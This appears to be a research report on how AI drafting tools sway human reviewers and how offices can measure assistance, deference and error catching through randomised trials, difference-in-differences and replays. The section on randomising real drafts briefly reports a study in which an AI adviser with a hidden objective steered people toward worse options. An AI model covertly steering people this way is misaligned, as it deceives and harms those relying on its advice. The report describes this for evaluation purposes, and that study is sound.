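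The more worrying result comes from 38 cases in which the analyst stated a preference before the agent did. Analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent then argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 53 percentage points. This estimate subtracts the switches that occur under agreement, because people sometimes change their minds for reasons unrelated to the agent.

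This is close to what the weight of advice measures, but for a choice instead of a number. It has an advantage over most weight-of-advice data because a coin flip determined whether the adviser disagreed. Real advisers disagree more often when the first answer is wrong, so some of the people who switch are responding to their own mistake. But there were only 38 cases, and analysts who announce a preference early may differ from those who don't.

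One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and wrote a detailed plan before using the agent, according to 新智元. The agent wrote the code, then argued against two of the plan's choices. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation."

### The analysts' own accounts

After the task, the analysts filled in a questionnaire about why they had chosen each option over the alternative, without being able to look back at their conversation with the agent. Most remembered their choices accurately. When explaining them, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Fifty-two percent rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

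These figures don't show that the analysts were hiding anything. They were asked for their reasons, and someone explaining why they weighted every farm equally would normally give the reason without saying who suggested it. Some of the agent's arguments were probably standard ones that an experienced analyst could produce unprompted, although that is a poor explanation for answers that nearly match the agent's wording.

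Many offices ask reviewers to record why they approved a draft, and take a sensible reason as evidence of independent judgement. In this trial, analysts could give sensible reasons for an option that a coin had chosen, so such records may not show that the reviewer judged independently. The analysts' confidence was no better as evidence. On a scale from 0 (no better than a coin flip) to 100 (willing to stake their professional reputation), analysts who followed every lean averaged 71, and those who departed from at least one averaged 73.

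People also misjudged outside influences before generative AI. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which manipulated asking prices on property listings swayed estate agents as much as students. The students admitted the influence, but the estate agents largely denied it. Turner concludes from the lean trial that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

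### How much the trial can support

Herdagdelen and colleagues publicly registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started, KIberblick reports. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing which one gives the best result, and registering late weakens that protection. The delay probably makes little difference to the 72-point effect, which comes from the most obvious comparison in the data and is far too large for a minor change of method to remove. It is a bigger concern for the effects on the recommendation and on switching, where the samples were smaller and the outcome could be defined in more ways.

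The trial also used a single task with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and just under a third had two years or less of professional experience in analysis. A caseworker with ten years in the same office might hold firmer views. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, says that experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect. But 50 people are too few to rule out fairly large differences between groups.

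The agent had instructions to advocate, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. A draft letter that states "12 months" without arguing for it could have a weaker effect, or a stronger one if reviewers don't notice that there was a choice to make.

The trial's main limitation is that it does not measure harm. Both options were defensible, so an analyst who followed the agent had not made a mistake, and one who saw the options as equally good lost nothing by accepting the agent's choice. Reviewers who accept an agent's choice of weighting may still reject a wrong payment amount, so the 72-point effect does not mean that they would catch only 28% of errors. Researchers can test how often reviewers catch errors only by giving them drafts that are deliberately wrong.

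Another 11 analysts did the task without AI. Six of them made serious errors in method or code, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent, and their median time was 90 minutes instead of 65. A difference in error rates this large would rarely arise by chance, even in a sample this small. But the 11 were not a randomised control group, so the difference may partly reflect who they were. If it holds up, the agent improved the work while also largely determining its judgement calls. Both can be true, because the errors concern the effect of assistance and the leans concern deference.

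Deferring to an agent with randomly assigned leans also has different consequences from deferring to a real product. In the trial, the leans towards each option roughly balanced out across the analysts. When the researchers ran the agent with no assigned lean, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If many teams use that agent and defer as much as these analysts did, they will tend to make the same choices, and their agreement could look like independent confirmation. A reviewer who checks each analysis for mistakes would not notice this problem, because no single analysis contains a mistake.

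### Isolating one feature of a text

The coin flip in the lean trial changed everything the agent did because of its lean, including its position, its arguments and perhaps the code it wrote. The trial can therefore show whether the agent sways people, but not which part of a draft sways them, which an office needs to know if it wants to redesign its drafts.

Suppose the office suspects that reviewers too readily approve drafts that sound certain. To test this, it tells the model to write a randomly chosen half of the drafts in a confident tone. Those drafts may also be shorter and mention fewer exceptions. If reviewers approve them more often, the office can attribute the difference to the instruction, because it was assigned at random, but can't tell whether tone, length or missing exceptions caused it.

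Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, offer a way to separate one such feature from the rest. Their example comes from an earlier experiment by Fong and Grimmer, in which 1,886 voters rated biographies of political candidates from 0 to 100. The biographies of candidates with military experience also differed from the others in education, family and length. The method goes as follows:

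1. Write some prompts that ask for the feature, such as military experience, and some that don't. Assign a prompt at random for each reader, and have a language model generate the text.
2. Show the text to the reader and record the outcome, here a rating.
3. Code whether each text really contains the feature. People may have to do this, since a model doesn't always follow its prompt.
4. Save the model's internal representation of the text, which is the set of numbers inside the network from which it generates the words.
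5. Train a second neural network to condense those numbers into a short summary of everything else in the text that affects the outcome. Imai and Nakamura call this summary a deconfounder.
6. Compare texts with and without the feature, adjusting for the summary.

The main innovation is the use of the internal representation. Earlier methods had to derive a numerical description from the finished text, usually with a separate embedding model. Here researchers have the numbers that produced the text, and those numbers contain everything about how the prompt shaped it.

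The last step uses double machine learning, a technique that fits prediction models on one part of the data and applies them to another. For each text, the models predict the outcome with the feature (m₁) and without it (m₀), and the probability p that a text with the same other features would contain it. T is 1 if the text has the feature and 0 if not, and Y is the actual outcome. The usual estimate is the average over all texts of:

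m₁ − m₀ + T(Y − m₁)/p − (1 − T)(Y − m₀)/(1 − p)

The first two terms are the predicted effect. The others correct it for prediction errors, giving more weight to texts in which the feature's presence or absence was unusual.

This formula also shows why the method needs overlap, meaning that p must be above 0 and below 1 for every kind of text. If p is 0.02, a text with the feature counts 50 times, so a few odd texts can dominate the result. If p is 0 or 1, the formula divides by zero. This would happen if every confident draft were short and every cautious draft long, because there would be no long confident drafts to compare with long cautious ones.

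Adjusting for the whole internal representation would break the overlap condition. The representation includes the feature, so anyone who knew the representation could tell whether the text was confident, and p would be 0 or 1 for every text. The deconfounder is supposed to avoid this by leaving out the feature and keeping the other influences on the outcome.

A study can isolate the effect of one feature of a draft only if that feature and the other influences are separable, meaning that neither determines the other. Tone and length are separable because a writer can change one and keep the other. A letter's decision and its explanation are often inseparable. For example, a letter that grants a benefit cannot also include the reasons for refusing it, so no method can estimate the effect of the refusal while holding those reasons fixed.

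In simulations with biographies written by Llama 3, the method had less bias and smaller errors than earlier methods, and its confidence intervals contained the true effect about as often as they should. When applied to the voters' actual ratings, it showed a significant effect of military experience. The simulations are better evidence of accuracy because the true effect on real voters is unknown. But the researchers chose how the simulated outcomes depended on the texts, and real readers may respond in more complicated ways.

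For AI drafts, the most natural reader is the reviewer. An office could use the method to estimate whether a confident tone makes a reviewer less likely to change the decision. It would face some complications that a survey of voters does not:

- The internal representation is available only for open models, whose internals anyone can inspect. An office that uses a closed commercial model can have an open one repeat each draft exactly and use that model's representation instead. Imai and Nakamura tested such repetition and found that it worked well.
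- Any voter can read any biography, but a draft letter has to fit its case. The office should flip the coin after choosing the case, and adjust for the recorded facts of the case as well as the text.
- Reviewers edit the drafts, so the features of the final letter are no longer random. If the outcome is how the claimant responds, the office can estimate the effect of a feature in the draft, after whatever reviewers did to it, but can't use the same coin flip to isolate that feature in the final letter.

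Reviewers may also perceive the same draft differently, with one finding it confident and another merely clear. But the basic method assumes that the text alone determines whether the feature is present. Imai and Nakamura extend the method to perceived features, using the feature in the text as a source of variation in what readers perceive.

### Why a whole text is too many treatments

Without strong assumptions, a study has to choose which feature of the letter to test, because there are too many possible letters to estimate the effect of every part at once. Even 20 words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 1,000 could form 10⁶⁰ different sequences. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, use the example of an instructor who wants to write a course description that attracts more students. Almost no description appears twice in the university's records,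 so the instructor has no comparable group for estimating the effect of a particular one. That estimate would also be of little use, since nobody would give every course the same description.

Describing texts by their features reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. Suppose each feature adds a fixed amount to the outcome:

Y = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ + noise

Here the x's are the features and the b's are their effects. With 2,000 features and only 500 letters, infinitely many sets of effects fit the data equally well. The usual solution is to assume sparsity, meaning that nearly all the effects are zero. If only ten of the 2,000 features matter, and they don't always appear together, statistical methods can often find them in 500 letters.

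The sparsity assumption may be wrong for letters, because a reader's reaction could easily depend on many small things, such as the greeting, the order of the paragraphs and how much the letter sounds like a form. Assuming sparsity also doesn't help separate features that always occur together. If every warm letter in the sample is also detailed, a three-point gain in satisfaction could be due to the warmth, the detail or both.

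Wibisono and Wang search for the single feature with the largest effect. They consider only features that are reasonably often present and reasonably often absent, which builds overlap into the search. The user first separates the content that must stay the same, such as a course's subject, from the style that may change. Their method then compares the average outcome when the mix of texts shifts towards the feature with the average when it shifts away. It can also rewrite a text to display more of the feature.

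This is a good way to generate ideas. An office that finds a feature this way should test it on new drafts before acting on it, because the largest effect found in a search tends to be partly due to chance.

### Fixing a few features in advance

Most offices would do better to choose two or three features before they begin and randomise each one separately. Three features with two values each make only eight versions of a draft. In a sample of 800 drafts, about 400 have each value of each feature, so every comparison can use all 800. If about half of the final results are of one kind, the margin of error for each comparison is around 7 percentage points. With 200 drafts it would be about 14 points, which is small enough to detect an effect like the one in the lean trial but not one like Dane County's.

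Ten features would create 1,024 versions, more than the number of drafts. The office could still compare averages for each feature, but it would learn little about how the features interact. It would also have a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of finding at least one "significant" effect even if no feature mattered.

Where possible, the office should vary one passage and keep the rest of the draft identical, instead of asking the model for a new letter. If software inserts either "6 months" or "12 months" into an otherwise finished draft, no other feature changes, so Imai and Nakamura's adjustment is unnecessary. But any sentences that give reasons for the period have to change with it, or reviewers may be reacting to a letter that contradicts itself.

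Other experiments separate features that normally go together. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants compared three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas. One adviser matched both the decision that the participant's values favoured and the reasons behind it, another matched only the decision, and the third matched only the reasons. The study measured which adviser people preferred, but an office could use the same approach to test whether reviewers respond to a draft's conclusion or to its argument. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) independently varied whether a score on a student's work was too harsh or too lenient and whether it was labelled as coming from a person or an AI.

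### Randomising real drafts

When the drafts concern real people, restricting them to defensible alternatives is also an ethical safeguard, because everyone still gets a decision that a competent official could have made. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment without that restriction. An AI adviser with a hidden objective steered people towards options designed to be worse, and shifted their preferences by up to 38 percentage points in financial scenarios. Doing that in a live benefits office would mean deliberately trying to give some claimants worse decisions.

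Deciding which choices are defensible requires a stricter test than the opinion of whoever is running the study. The office could show a sample of cases to several experienced officials, without an AI draft, and randomise only the kinds of choice on which they disagree or say they would sign either version. It should leave out cases where one option is clearly better for the person concerned. For example, a claimant with high rent and no savings may need 12 months to repay, even if the rules permit 6. The AI should also be allowed to drop its lean when the facts of a case go against it, as the agent in the lean trial was. The office must still count such a case under its assigned lean, because moving or excluding it would undo the randomisation.

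Even defensible options can have different consequences, and two claimants in the same position might get different repayment periods because of a coin flip. Some legal systems may not allow this, particularly where an official has to give reasons for each decision. But without randomisation, the AI may already propose the same period in nearly every draft without anyone having checked whether it is the better one. Randomising the proposed period lets the office find out how much the proposal matters. A change of model version can sometimes provide similar variation, though it makes the effect harder to isolate.

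Staff have an interest in this too, since the study examines their work. The office can tell them beforehand that it will vary some drafts for research, without saying which ones or how. That may make reviewers more careful than usual, and the study would then understate how much they usually defer to the drafts. Keeping the study secret avoids this problem, but staff may reasonably feel that their employer tricked them, and the office needs their trust because it relies on them to report bad drafts.

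If randomising live decisions is unacceptable, reviewers can work on copies of closed cases with randomised drafts. No claimant is affected, and the office can randomise choices that it would not leave to chance in a live case. But reviewers know that nothing depends on their answers, so they may read less carefully than when someone's income is at stake.

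## What to do when nobody works without the AI

An organisation that has given the AI tool to everyone may no longer produce any unaided work, which researchers need as a comparison to estimate the effect of assistance. Varying what the drafts propose shows how much reviewers defer to them, but not how well reviewers would have done without them. The effect of review is easier to track, because experts can still grade saved drafts alongside the final versions.

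### When the last office adopts

Suppose a benefits agency has two offices. North gets a drafting tool in January and South gets it in July. Their error rates are:

| | Year before | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 12% | 8% (tool) | 7% (tool) |
| South | 14% | 13% | 9% (tool) |

In the first half of the year, errors fell by 4 points in North and 1 point in South, so the tool's estimated effect is a fall of 3 points. From July, both offices use the tool, so we can't observe what the error rate would have been without it. Errors might have kept falling slowly, to 10% in North and 12% in South, in which case the tool still prevents 3 errors per 100 decisions. If the agency also simplified its application form in July, errors might have fallen to 7% and 9% anyway, in which case the tool now prevents none. If claims became harder, errors might have risen to 14% and 16%,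 in which case the tool prevents 7. The parallel-trends assumption holds in all three cases, since the offices stay 2 points apart, and all three fit the table exactly.

North is a valid comparison for South's switch in July only if the tool's effect in North stayed the same all year. The comparison again gives 3 points, because South's errors fell by 4 points and North's by 1, but the effect in North may have grown as staff learned to use the tool or shrunk as they stopped reading the drafts. *Treatment Effects in Staggered Adoption Designs with Non-Parallel Trends* (Callaway and Tsyawo, 2023) gives the general rule that once every unit has the treatment, no design that relies on a comparison group can recover its effect, so researchers usually drop the later periods. The agency is left with a valid estimate for North from January to June, when staff were just starting to use the tool.

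### Offices that barely use the tool

Offices that all have a tool may still use it to different degrees. de Chaisemartin, Ciccia and colleagues (2024), in *Difference-in-Differences Estimators When No Unit Remains Untreated*, take advantage of this. In their setting, no unit has the treatment in the first period and every unit has some of it in the second. Units with almost none serve as the control group:

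effect per unit of use = (average change everywhere − average change where use is near zero) / average use

Suppose offices use AI drafts in 40% of cases on average, and error rates fall by 5 percentage points across all offices but by 1 point in offices that hardly use the tool. Dividing the 4-point difference by 0.4 gives 10, so using a draft makes a decision 10 percentage points less likely to be wrong. This average gives more weight to the offices that use the tool most.

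The method assumes that, without the tool, the light users would have followed the same trend as everyone else. The agency can check this if it has data from earlier years. The method also assumes that a tiny amount of use has a tiny effect, which would be wrong if the tool's arrival changed how staff wrote even the letters they wrote without it.

This method loses precision because it estimates the trend from the few offices near zero. Halving the error takes nearly six times as many offices, compared with four times as many for an ordinary average. In simulations with 100 units, intervals designed to contain the true effect 95% of the time did so only 89–92% of the time. An agency with a dozen offices is unlikely to learn much from this method.

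If every office uses the tool substantially, the price is much higher. De Chaisemartin and colleagues prove that any effect, of any size and in either direction, then fits the data under parallel trends. Researchers can recover less ambitious quantities by adding assumptions that earlier data can't check:

- **The direction of the effect.** The effect per drafted case in the lightest-using offices must not be too many times larger than the average. If those offices draft 10% of cases and the average is 40%, the limit is four times.
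- **The effect compared with the lowest level of use.** Going from no use to 10% must have the same effect in the lightest-using offices as it does on average across all offices.

They also provide a quick test for whether a near-zero group exists, which divides the lowest level of use by the gap between the lowest and second-lowest levels. If the result is above 19, the test rejects a near-zero group at the 5% level. If the two offices with the lowest use are at 10% and 10.4%, the result is 25, so they fail. If they are at 2% and 5%, the result is 0.67, so the agency can go ahead.

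All of this requires records from before the tool was introduced. If every office already uses it when the records begin, an evaluator can use the method in *Difference-in-Differences for Continuous Treatments and Instruments with Stayers* (de Chaisemartin, D'Haultfœuille and colleagues, 2022), which compares offices whose use changes with offices that started at the same level and stayed there. If two offices draft half their cases with AI and one of them goes up to 80%, the comparison estimates the effect of going from 50% to 80%, but not the effect of the first 50%.

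Sometimes AI use rises in every office, but faster in some than in others. A common way to estimate its effect is to divide the difference in how much outcomes changed by the difference in how much use changed. *Fuzzy Differences-in-Differences* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2015) shows that this ratio measures a causal effect only under strong assumptions that the effect is the same across groups and over time. The paper's alternative estimators avoid those assumptions but need a control group whose use is stable.

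### Old records as a baseline

The usual substitute for an unaided group is the work staff did before the tool arrived. The Colorado trial by Magesh and colleagues is a good test of this substitute because it had both old records and new unaided work on the same claims.

Colorado's adjudicators decide who qualifies for unemployment benefits, and they send follow-up questions if a claimant's account is incomplete or the employer disputes it. Magesh and colleagues trained a small version of Llama 3 to draft these questions, using 46,000 examples based on the work of the state's most experienced adjudicators. The claims had to stay inside the agency's computer system, which ruled out the strongest commercial models.

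Eight adjudicators then worked through a sample of 200 closed claims in which the worker had quit. The researchers assigned each claim to four of them, two with the tool and two without. Adjudicators alternated between a week with the tool and a week without it, and chance decided which came first. They produced 788 questionnaires. Six reviewers from the agency compared pairs of questionnaires for the same claim, without knowing where either came from, and judged which would be better to send. They made 1,598 comparisons in all, including these:

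| Comparison | Reviewers' preference | Pairs | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI draft alone or historical questionnaire | AI draft 54%, historical 31% | 90 | 0.1 |
| Unaided trial work or historical questionnaire | Unaided 56%, historical 26% | 105 | 0.001 |
| AI-assisted or unaided trial work | No clear difference | 750 | 0.37 |
| AI-assisted trial work or AI draft alone | AI-assisted | 202 | below 0.001 |

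An agency with only the old records for comparison might have bought the tool because of the 54% to 31% result. But adjudicators working without the tool beat the old records by a similar margin, and giving them the tool produced no measurable improvement. Magesh and colleagues say the model "significantly outperformed" the historical baseline, but that wording is too strong for a p-value of 0.1.

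They offer three explanations for why unaided work in the trial was better than the historical record:

1. The adjudicators were not a random sample and may have been more expert than average.
2. They had no backlog to clear, and the trial software put the relevant information in one place.
3. They knew that they were in a study and may have taken more care, which researchers call a Hawthorne effect.

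The trial can't separate these explanations. It also excluded claims that the eight adjudicators had handled originally, so the old questionnaires were always someone else's work. If an agency compares an AI pilot with old files, any of the three could make the pilot look better than it is.

The old record is still relevant because it shows what claimants received when staff were busy. Magesh and colleagues argue that the model would probably help when caseloads surge and an agency has to hire inexperienced people. This is plausible, but busy staff would also have less time to correct the drafts. In the trial, staff sent only 22% of drafts unchanged, and their edits clearly improved on what the model had written, even though AI assistance had no detectable benefit.

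The adjudicators' opinions would have been misleading too. All eight called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. Yet it saved an average of only four seconds per questionnaire, which could easily be due to chance, and raised the number of questions from 3.8 to 4.3. Two adjudicators said the tool often helped them find new topics, and the reviewers strongly preferred those two people's AI-assisted work to work done without the tool. The tool may help weaker staff catch up, but two people are too few to establish that.

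An agency that wants to use old records can adapt the trial's control group by having current staff redo a sample of old cases without AI. Graders then compare the new results with the original files without knowing which is which. Any difference shows how far changes in staff or working conditions, or the attention of researchers, have shifted the baseline.

### Withholding some drafts at random

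A stronger fix is to have software pick a small share of incoming cases at random for staff to handle without a draft. Suppose an office has 10,000 cases a year and withholds drafts from 5% of them. If staff get 12% of those 500 cases wrong and 7% of the 9,500 cases with drafts, the drafts lower the error rate by 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Splitting the cases equally would cut the margin to about 1 point, but half the office's claimants would then miss any benefit from the drafts. If experts have to grade each case by hand, they can grade all 500 cases without drafts and just 500 of those with drafts, which widens the margin only to 3.6 points.

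The software should still write a draft for each withheld case and save it where staff can't see it. Experts can then grade the unreviewed draft and the unaided decision for the same case. The hidden drafts also show how often staff would match the AI without seeing its output, the figure that made it possible to interpret the agreement rate in Dane County.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) used random withholding with 16 software developers. The developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers believed afterwards that it had saved them 20% of their time. The tools are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current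 ones. But the developers' mistaken belief is a good reason to withhold drafts rather than rely on a staff survey.

Staff may paste a withheld case into a chatbot of their own. The office should still count that case as withheld, but record the chatbot use if it can. It can also exclude urgent cases, as long as it does so before the software makes its random choice.

### Asking for a view first

If managers won't let any case go without a draft, reviewers can record their own decision before they see it. Each case then gives an unaided and a reviewed decision from the same person, which makes the comparison more precise. Suppose an office does this in 400 cases. The reviewer's first decision is wrong in 48 and the final decision in 28, because seeing the draft led reviewers to fix 30 errors and make 10 new ones. The draft lowers the error rate by 5 percentage points, with a margin of error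 of about 3. If the office had instead compared 200 cases without drafts to 200 cases with drafts, the margin would be nearly 6 points.

This is weaker evidence than withholding the draft because the first decision may not be the one the person would have made alone. Someone who knows that a draft is coming may put in less effort, which would make assistance look more helpful than it is. People may also stick to what they have just written, which would make it look less helpful. The office also learns only the reviewer's intended decision, not the letter they would have written, so it can't use the method to study how claimants respond to the wording.

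### Outages and bans

When an AI system goes down, staff have to work without it. The timing isn't chosen with particular cases in mind, so an outage can serve as a natural experiment. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of AI outages, includes a study of people who write automated trading programs for blockchains. The study covers well over a hundred disruptions lasting from one hour to a day, and 8,997 blockchain addresses that run or release such programs.

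An eight-hour AI outage cut the number of addresses releasing a new program to 67% of the usual level that day. Over the next three days, the number was 82%, 66% and 123% of the usual level. Programs already running kept trading, as expected if the outage affected only the writing of new code. AI outages sometimes coincide with failures at the cloud companies that host software, and those failures could delay releases directly. Controlling for them did not change the result.

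The rise on the third day suggests that some developers waited for the tool to return. Staff in a benefits office might likewise put off difficult claims during an outage, so the claims they did decide would be easier or more urgent than usual. The office can reduce this problem by comparing all claims that arrived during the outage with all claims that arrived at similar times on other days, regardless of when staff decided them. But if staff finish many of the outage claims with AI after the tool returns, the difference will understate the effect of assistance.

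A ban lasts longer, so waiting it out is less attractive, but people have time to find a way round it. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) used Italy's sudden ban on ChatGPT in 2023, with data on more than 36,000 software developers in Italy and other European countries. According to a summary of research on the ban in *Beyond Code* (2025), losing ChatGPT had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of developers' output, but less experienced developers did better without it. Developers also closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests).

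Italians could get around the ban with a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country. Developers who did so still had ChatGPT but lost time setting up the VPN, so the results don't cleanly compare work with and without AI. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that researchers using natural experiments also often lack detailed data on performance in individual tasks. An office that saves its drafts and grades its decisions would have that data, but outages may be too rare and short to provide enough cases.

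### Running the AI on old cases

An office can also give the AI cases that staff decided before the AI existed, and compare its unreviewed drafts with the staff's unaided decisions. This estimates Y(unaided) − Y(draft), the difference between the effects of review and assistance. If the old decisions were wrong in 12% of cases and the AI's drafts for the same cases are wrong in 10%, the difference is 2 percentage points. If the office knows from current cases that review lowers the error rate by 3 points, then assistance lowers it by 5, provided that the old staff and cases resemble the current ones.

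Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, tried this with patients' messages to a US hospital system. They collected 146,000 conversations from January 2020 to September 2024, each with a patient's message and a clinician's reply. They trained models on 144,000 of these, and for 300 of the rest they compared AI drafts with the replies clinicians had sent. The models received only a summary of the patient's records from before the message. This restriction matters in any such replay, because a later diagnosis could give away the answer.

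The researchers scored each draft by how much of it a clinician would have to change to arrive at the real reply. A language model checked each sentence of the reply for matching content in the draft. Recall is the share of the reply that the draft already covered, and precision is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep. The score combines them:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

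If a draft covers two of a reply's five sentences and contains six sentences the clinician would delete, recall is 2/5, precision is 2/8 and the score is 0.31. Against the 300 real replies, average scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.15 across the different ways of prompting and training the models.

These low scores don't show that the drafts were bad. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician, the score was only 0.24. That figure comes from 40 partly synthetic messages, so it isn't directly comparable, but it shows how differently competent people answer the same message. On the public dataset of 100 such messages, the best commercial model scored 0.26. For privacy reasons, the researchers didn't test commercial models on the real messages.

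The choice of human replies for comparison also affects what the AI seems to get wrong. Questions about symptoms appeared in 2% of drafts from models without special prompting or training, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies. But the 36% is an average that includes replies written for the study, on a form with a separate box for such questions. Only about 5% of the replies sent to real patients included them. The AI's drafts therefore fell far short of an ideal reply but were much closer to normal practice.

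*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Dartmouth's July 2026 account of the study, says that physicians may spend more time editing drafts than they would spend writing replies themselves. The study can't establish this, because no clinician saw or edited a draft. The evidence is the experience of one co-author, the family doctor Timothy Burdick, who says that editing 75% of a message may take longer than writing it and guesses that the share has to fall below 30% before drafts help much. A real reviewer might also defer to the AI and accept a draft that differs from what they would have written, which a replay doesn't capture.

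A replay works better when the person and the AI start from the same material. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 essays from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, that students had revised after receiving an expert's comments. Three language models were given the same first drafts and comments. Their revisions moved much further from the originals than the students' did, and in a common direction, even when the models were asked for minimal edits. The researchers measured this distance partly with embeddings, so some of it may reflect wording rather than meaning. In some examples, though, the conclusion changed, such as when a model removed a student's claim that the drawbacks of self-driving cars outweigh their benefits.

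### Changes of model version

A new model version can show how much of an improvement in the drafts reaches the final result. The pass-through is the change in the final error rate divided by the change in the drafts' error rate. It can't show what staff would do unaided, because they still have drafts to work from.

Let D be the drafts' error rate, F the final error rate, c the catch rate and i the errors that reviewers introduce, as a share of all drafts. The error identity then gives, for the old and new versions:

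F₁ = (1 − c)D₁ + i

F₂ = (1 − c)D₂ + i

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes i:

F₂ − F₁ = (1 − c)(D₂ − D₁)

pass-through = (F₂ − F₁) / (D₂ − D₁) = 1 − c

Suppose a new version of the AI reduces the share of wrong drafts from 10% to 6%, and final errors fall from 7% to 4.6%. The pass-through is 2.4/4, or 0.6, which implies that reviewers miss 60% of draft errors and catch 40%. Missed draft errors then account for 6 percentage points of the original 7% (60% of 10%), and errors that reviewers introduced account for the other 1 point.

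A pass-through of 1 means that the whole improvement reaches the final result, as it would if reviewers approved every draft unchanged. A pass-through of 0 could mean that reviewers catch every error or that they ignore the drafts and write their own.

The calculation also requires that the mix of cases, the grading standard and anything else that affects errors stay the same when the model changes. Reviewers must introduce errors at the same rate and catch the same share of draft errors. A constant catch rate is doubtful, because a better model may remove the obvious errors and leave the subtle ones. Suppose the catch rate falls from 40% to 20% with the new version. Final errors are then 0.8 × 6% + 1% = 5.8%, and the pass-through is 1.2/4, or 0.3. Anyone who assumed a constant catch rate would conclude that reviewers catch 70% of errors, even though their catch rate had halved to 20%.

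An office that grades the draft and the final version of each case can avoid this mistake by calculating the catch rate separately for each model version. Pass-through is more useful to an office that has only overall error rates, or that wants to know whether a better model is worth paying for. Estimating pass-through takes a lot of data. With 2,000 graded cases under each version, the margin of error on the 0.6 would be nearly 0.3 either way. Randomly assigning cases to the two versions for a few weeks would keep changes in the caseload from distorting the estimate, but a change in the catch rate could still distort it.

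Experiments suggest that how much a better model improves people's work depends on the task. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks, either with one of 13 language models or without AI. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model raised the translators' grades by 0.18 standard deviations. A later experiment on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), also graded what the models produced alone. The models' own work improved with computing power, but the work of people using them showed no significant improvement (p ≈ 0.85). This doesn't rule out a modest gain, and grades don't measure error rates. Still, an office could pay for a better model and see little improvement in its letters.

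### Staff who have lost practice

Withholding drafts shows how current staff work without AI, but they may have been better at it before the tool arrived. Suppose they used to get 8% of decisions wrong, and now get 7% wrong with drafts and 12% wrong without them. The tool lowers errors by 5 points compared with taking it away today, but by only 1 point compared with never having bought it. If the caseload hasn't changed, the other 4 points reflect skill that staff have lost, and a larger loss would make the tool look even more valuable.

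*Generalizing Difference-in-Differences to Non-Canonical Settings* (2024) describes the statistical version of this problem. If a group was treated before the data begin, that treatment may have "changed the fundamentals", so the group's later results without treatment may not follow the pattern they would have followed if it had never been treated. The change can also be an improvement, as it seems to have been for the customer-support agents who worked faster during outages after months with an AI assistant.

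The 5-point comparison is useful to an office deciding whether to keep the tool, and the 1-point comparison to an agency that hasn't adopted it. If the office dropped the tool, its current staff would have to manage without it. Outages and recorded first views also depend on current staff, so they have the same limitation. Replays avoid it by using decisions made before the tool was introduced, but they bring back the problems of old records.

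An office can detect loss of skill by withholding the AI draft in a few cases, starting in the first week of the rollout, and tracking the error rate in those cases. If the rate rises while the cases stay equally difficult, staff are probably losing skill. Recruits who learned the job with AI need a separate comparison, since they have no earlier skill to lose.

### How the experiment changes behaviour

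Withholding some drafts can also change how people use the others. Raji and Liu (2025) point out in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that most trials assume the treatment assigned to one case doesn't affect the decision in another. A judge who sees recommendations in only half of cases might ignore them to treat everyone consistently, but rely on them once they appear in every case.

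In one model, the probability that a judge follows a recommendation they would otherwise have disagreed with is b + a × s, where s is the share of the judge's earlier cases that came with a recommendation. The judge's starting tendency to follow it is b, and a is the amount added if every earlier case came with one. Suppose b is 0.3, a is 0.4, and following every recommendation would raise the detention rate by 20 percentage points. If each judge sees recommendations in half of cases, the probability is 0.5 and the measured effect is 10 points. If some judges see them in every case and others in none, the probability among those who see them is 0.7 and the effect is 14 points. A trial that splits each judge's cases would therefore understate the effect of using the tool in every case.

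The model also supports withholding only a few drafts. If staff still get a draft in 95% of cases, the probability is 0.68 and the measured effect is 13.6 points, close to the effect of full use.

Exposure can also lead a trial to overstate the effect. If judges can act on only a limited number of high-risk warnings, they may respond less as warnings become more frequent, and a trial that splits each judge's cases would overstate the effect. Raji and Liu simulated this behaviour with data from the Dane County bail trial. Changing how the recommendations were spread across judges altered the estimated effect on decisions by up to ten times for one group of defendants, and hardly at all for another. These results show only what could happen if judges behaved as the models assume.

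Researchers on the bail trial tested whether earlier cases influenced later ones and found no significant sign that they did. Raji and Liu argue that the test could not have detected this problem, because it shuffled the order of cases without changing the overall share of cases with a recommendation.

To measure the effect of exposure to AI drafts, an office can randomly assign reviewers to get drafts in different shares of their cases, for example all, 80% or half. Exposure matters if reviewers who get more drafts also defer more to each one. This test takes many reviewers, because an office with six has only six people to compare, however many cases they handle. Small teams can compromise by alternating weeks, as in the Colorado trial, where each adjudicator worked entirely with or entirely without the tool for a week at a time. Habits from one week could still carry over into the next.

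## Planting known errors to measure what reviewers catch

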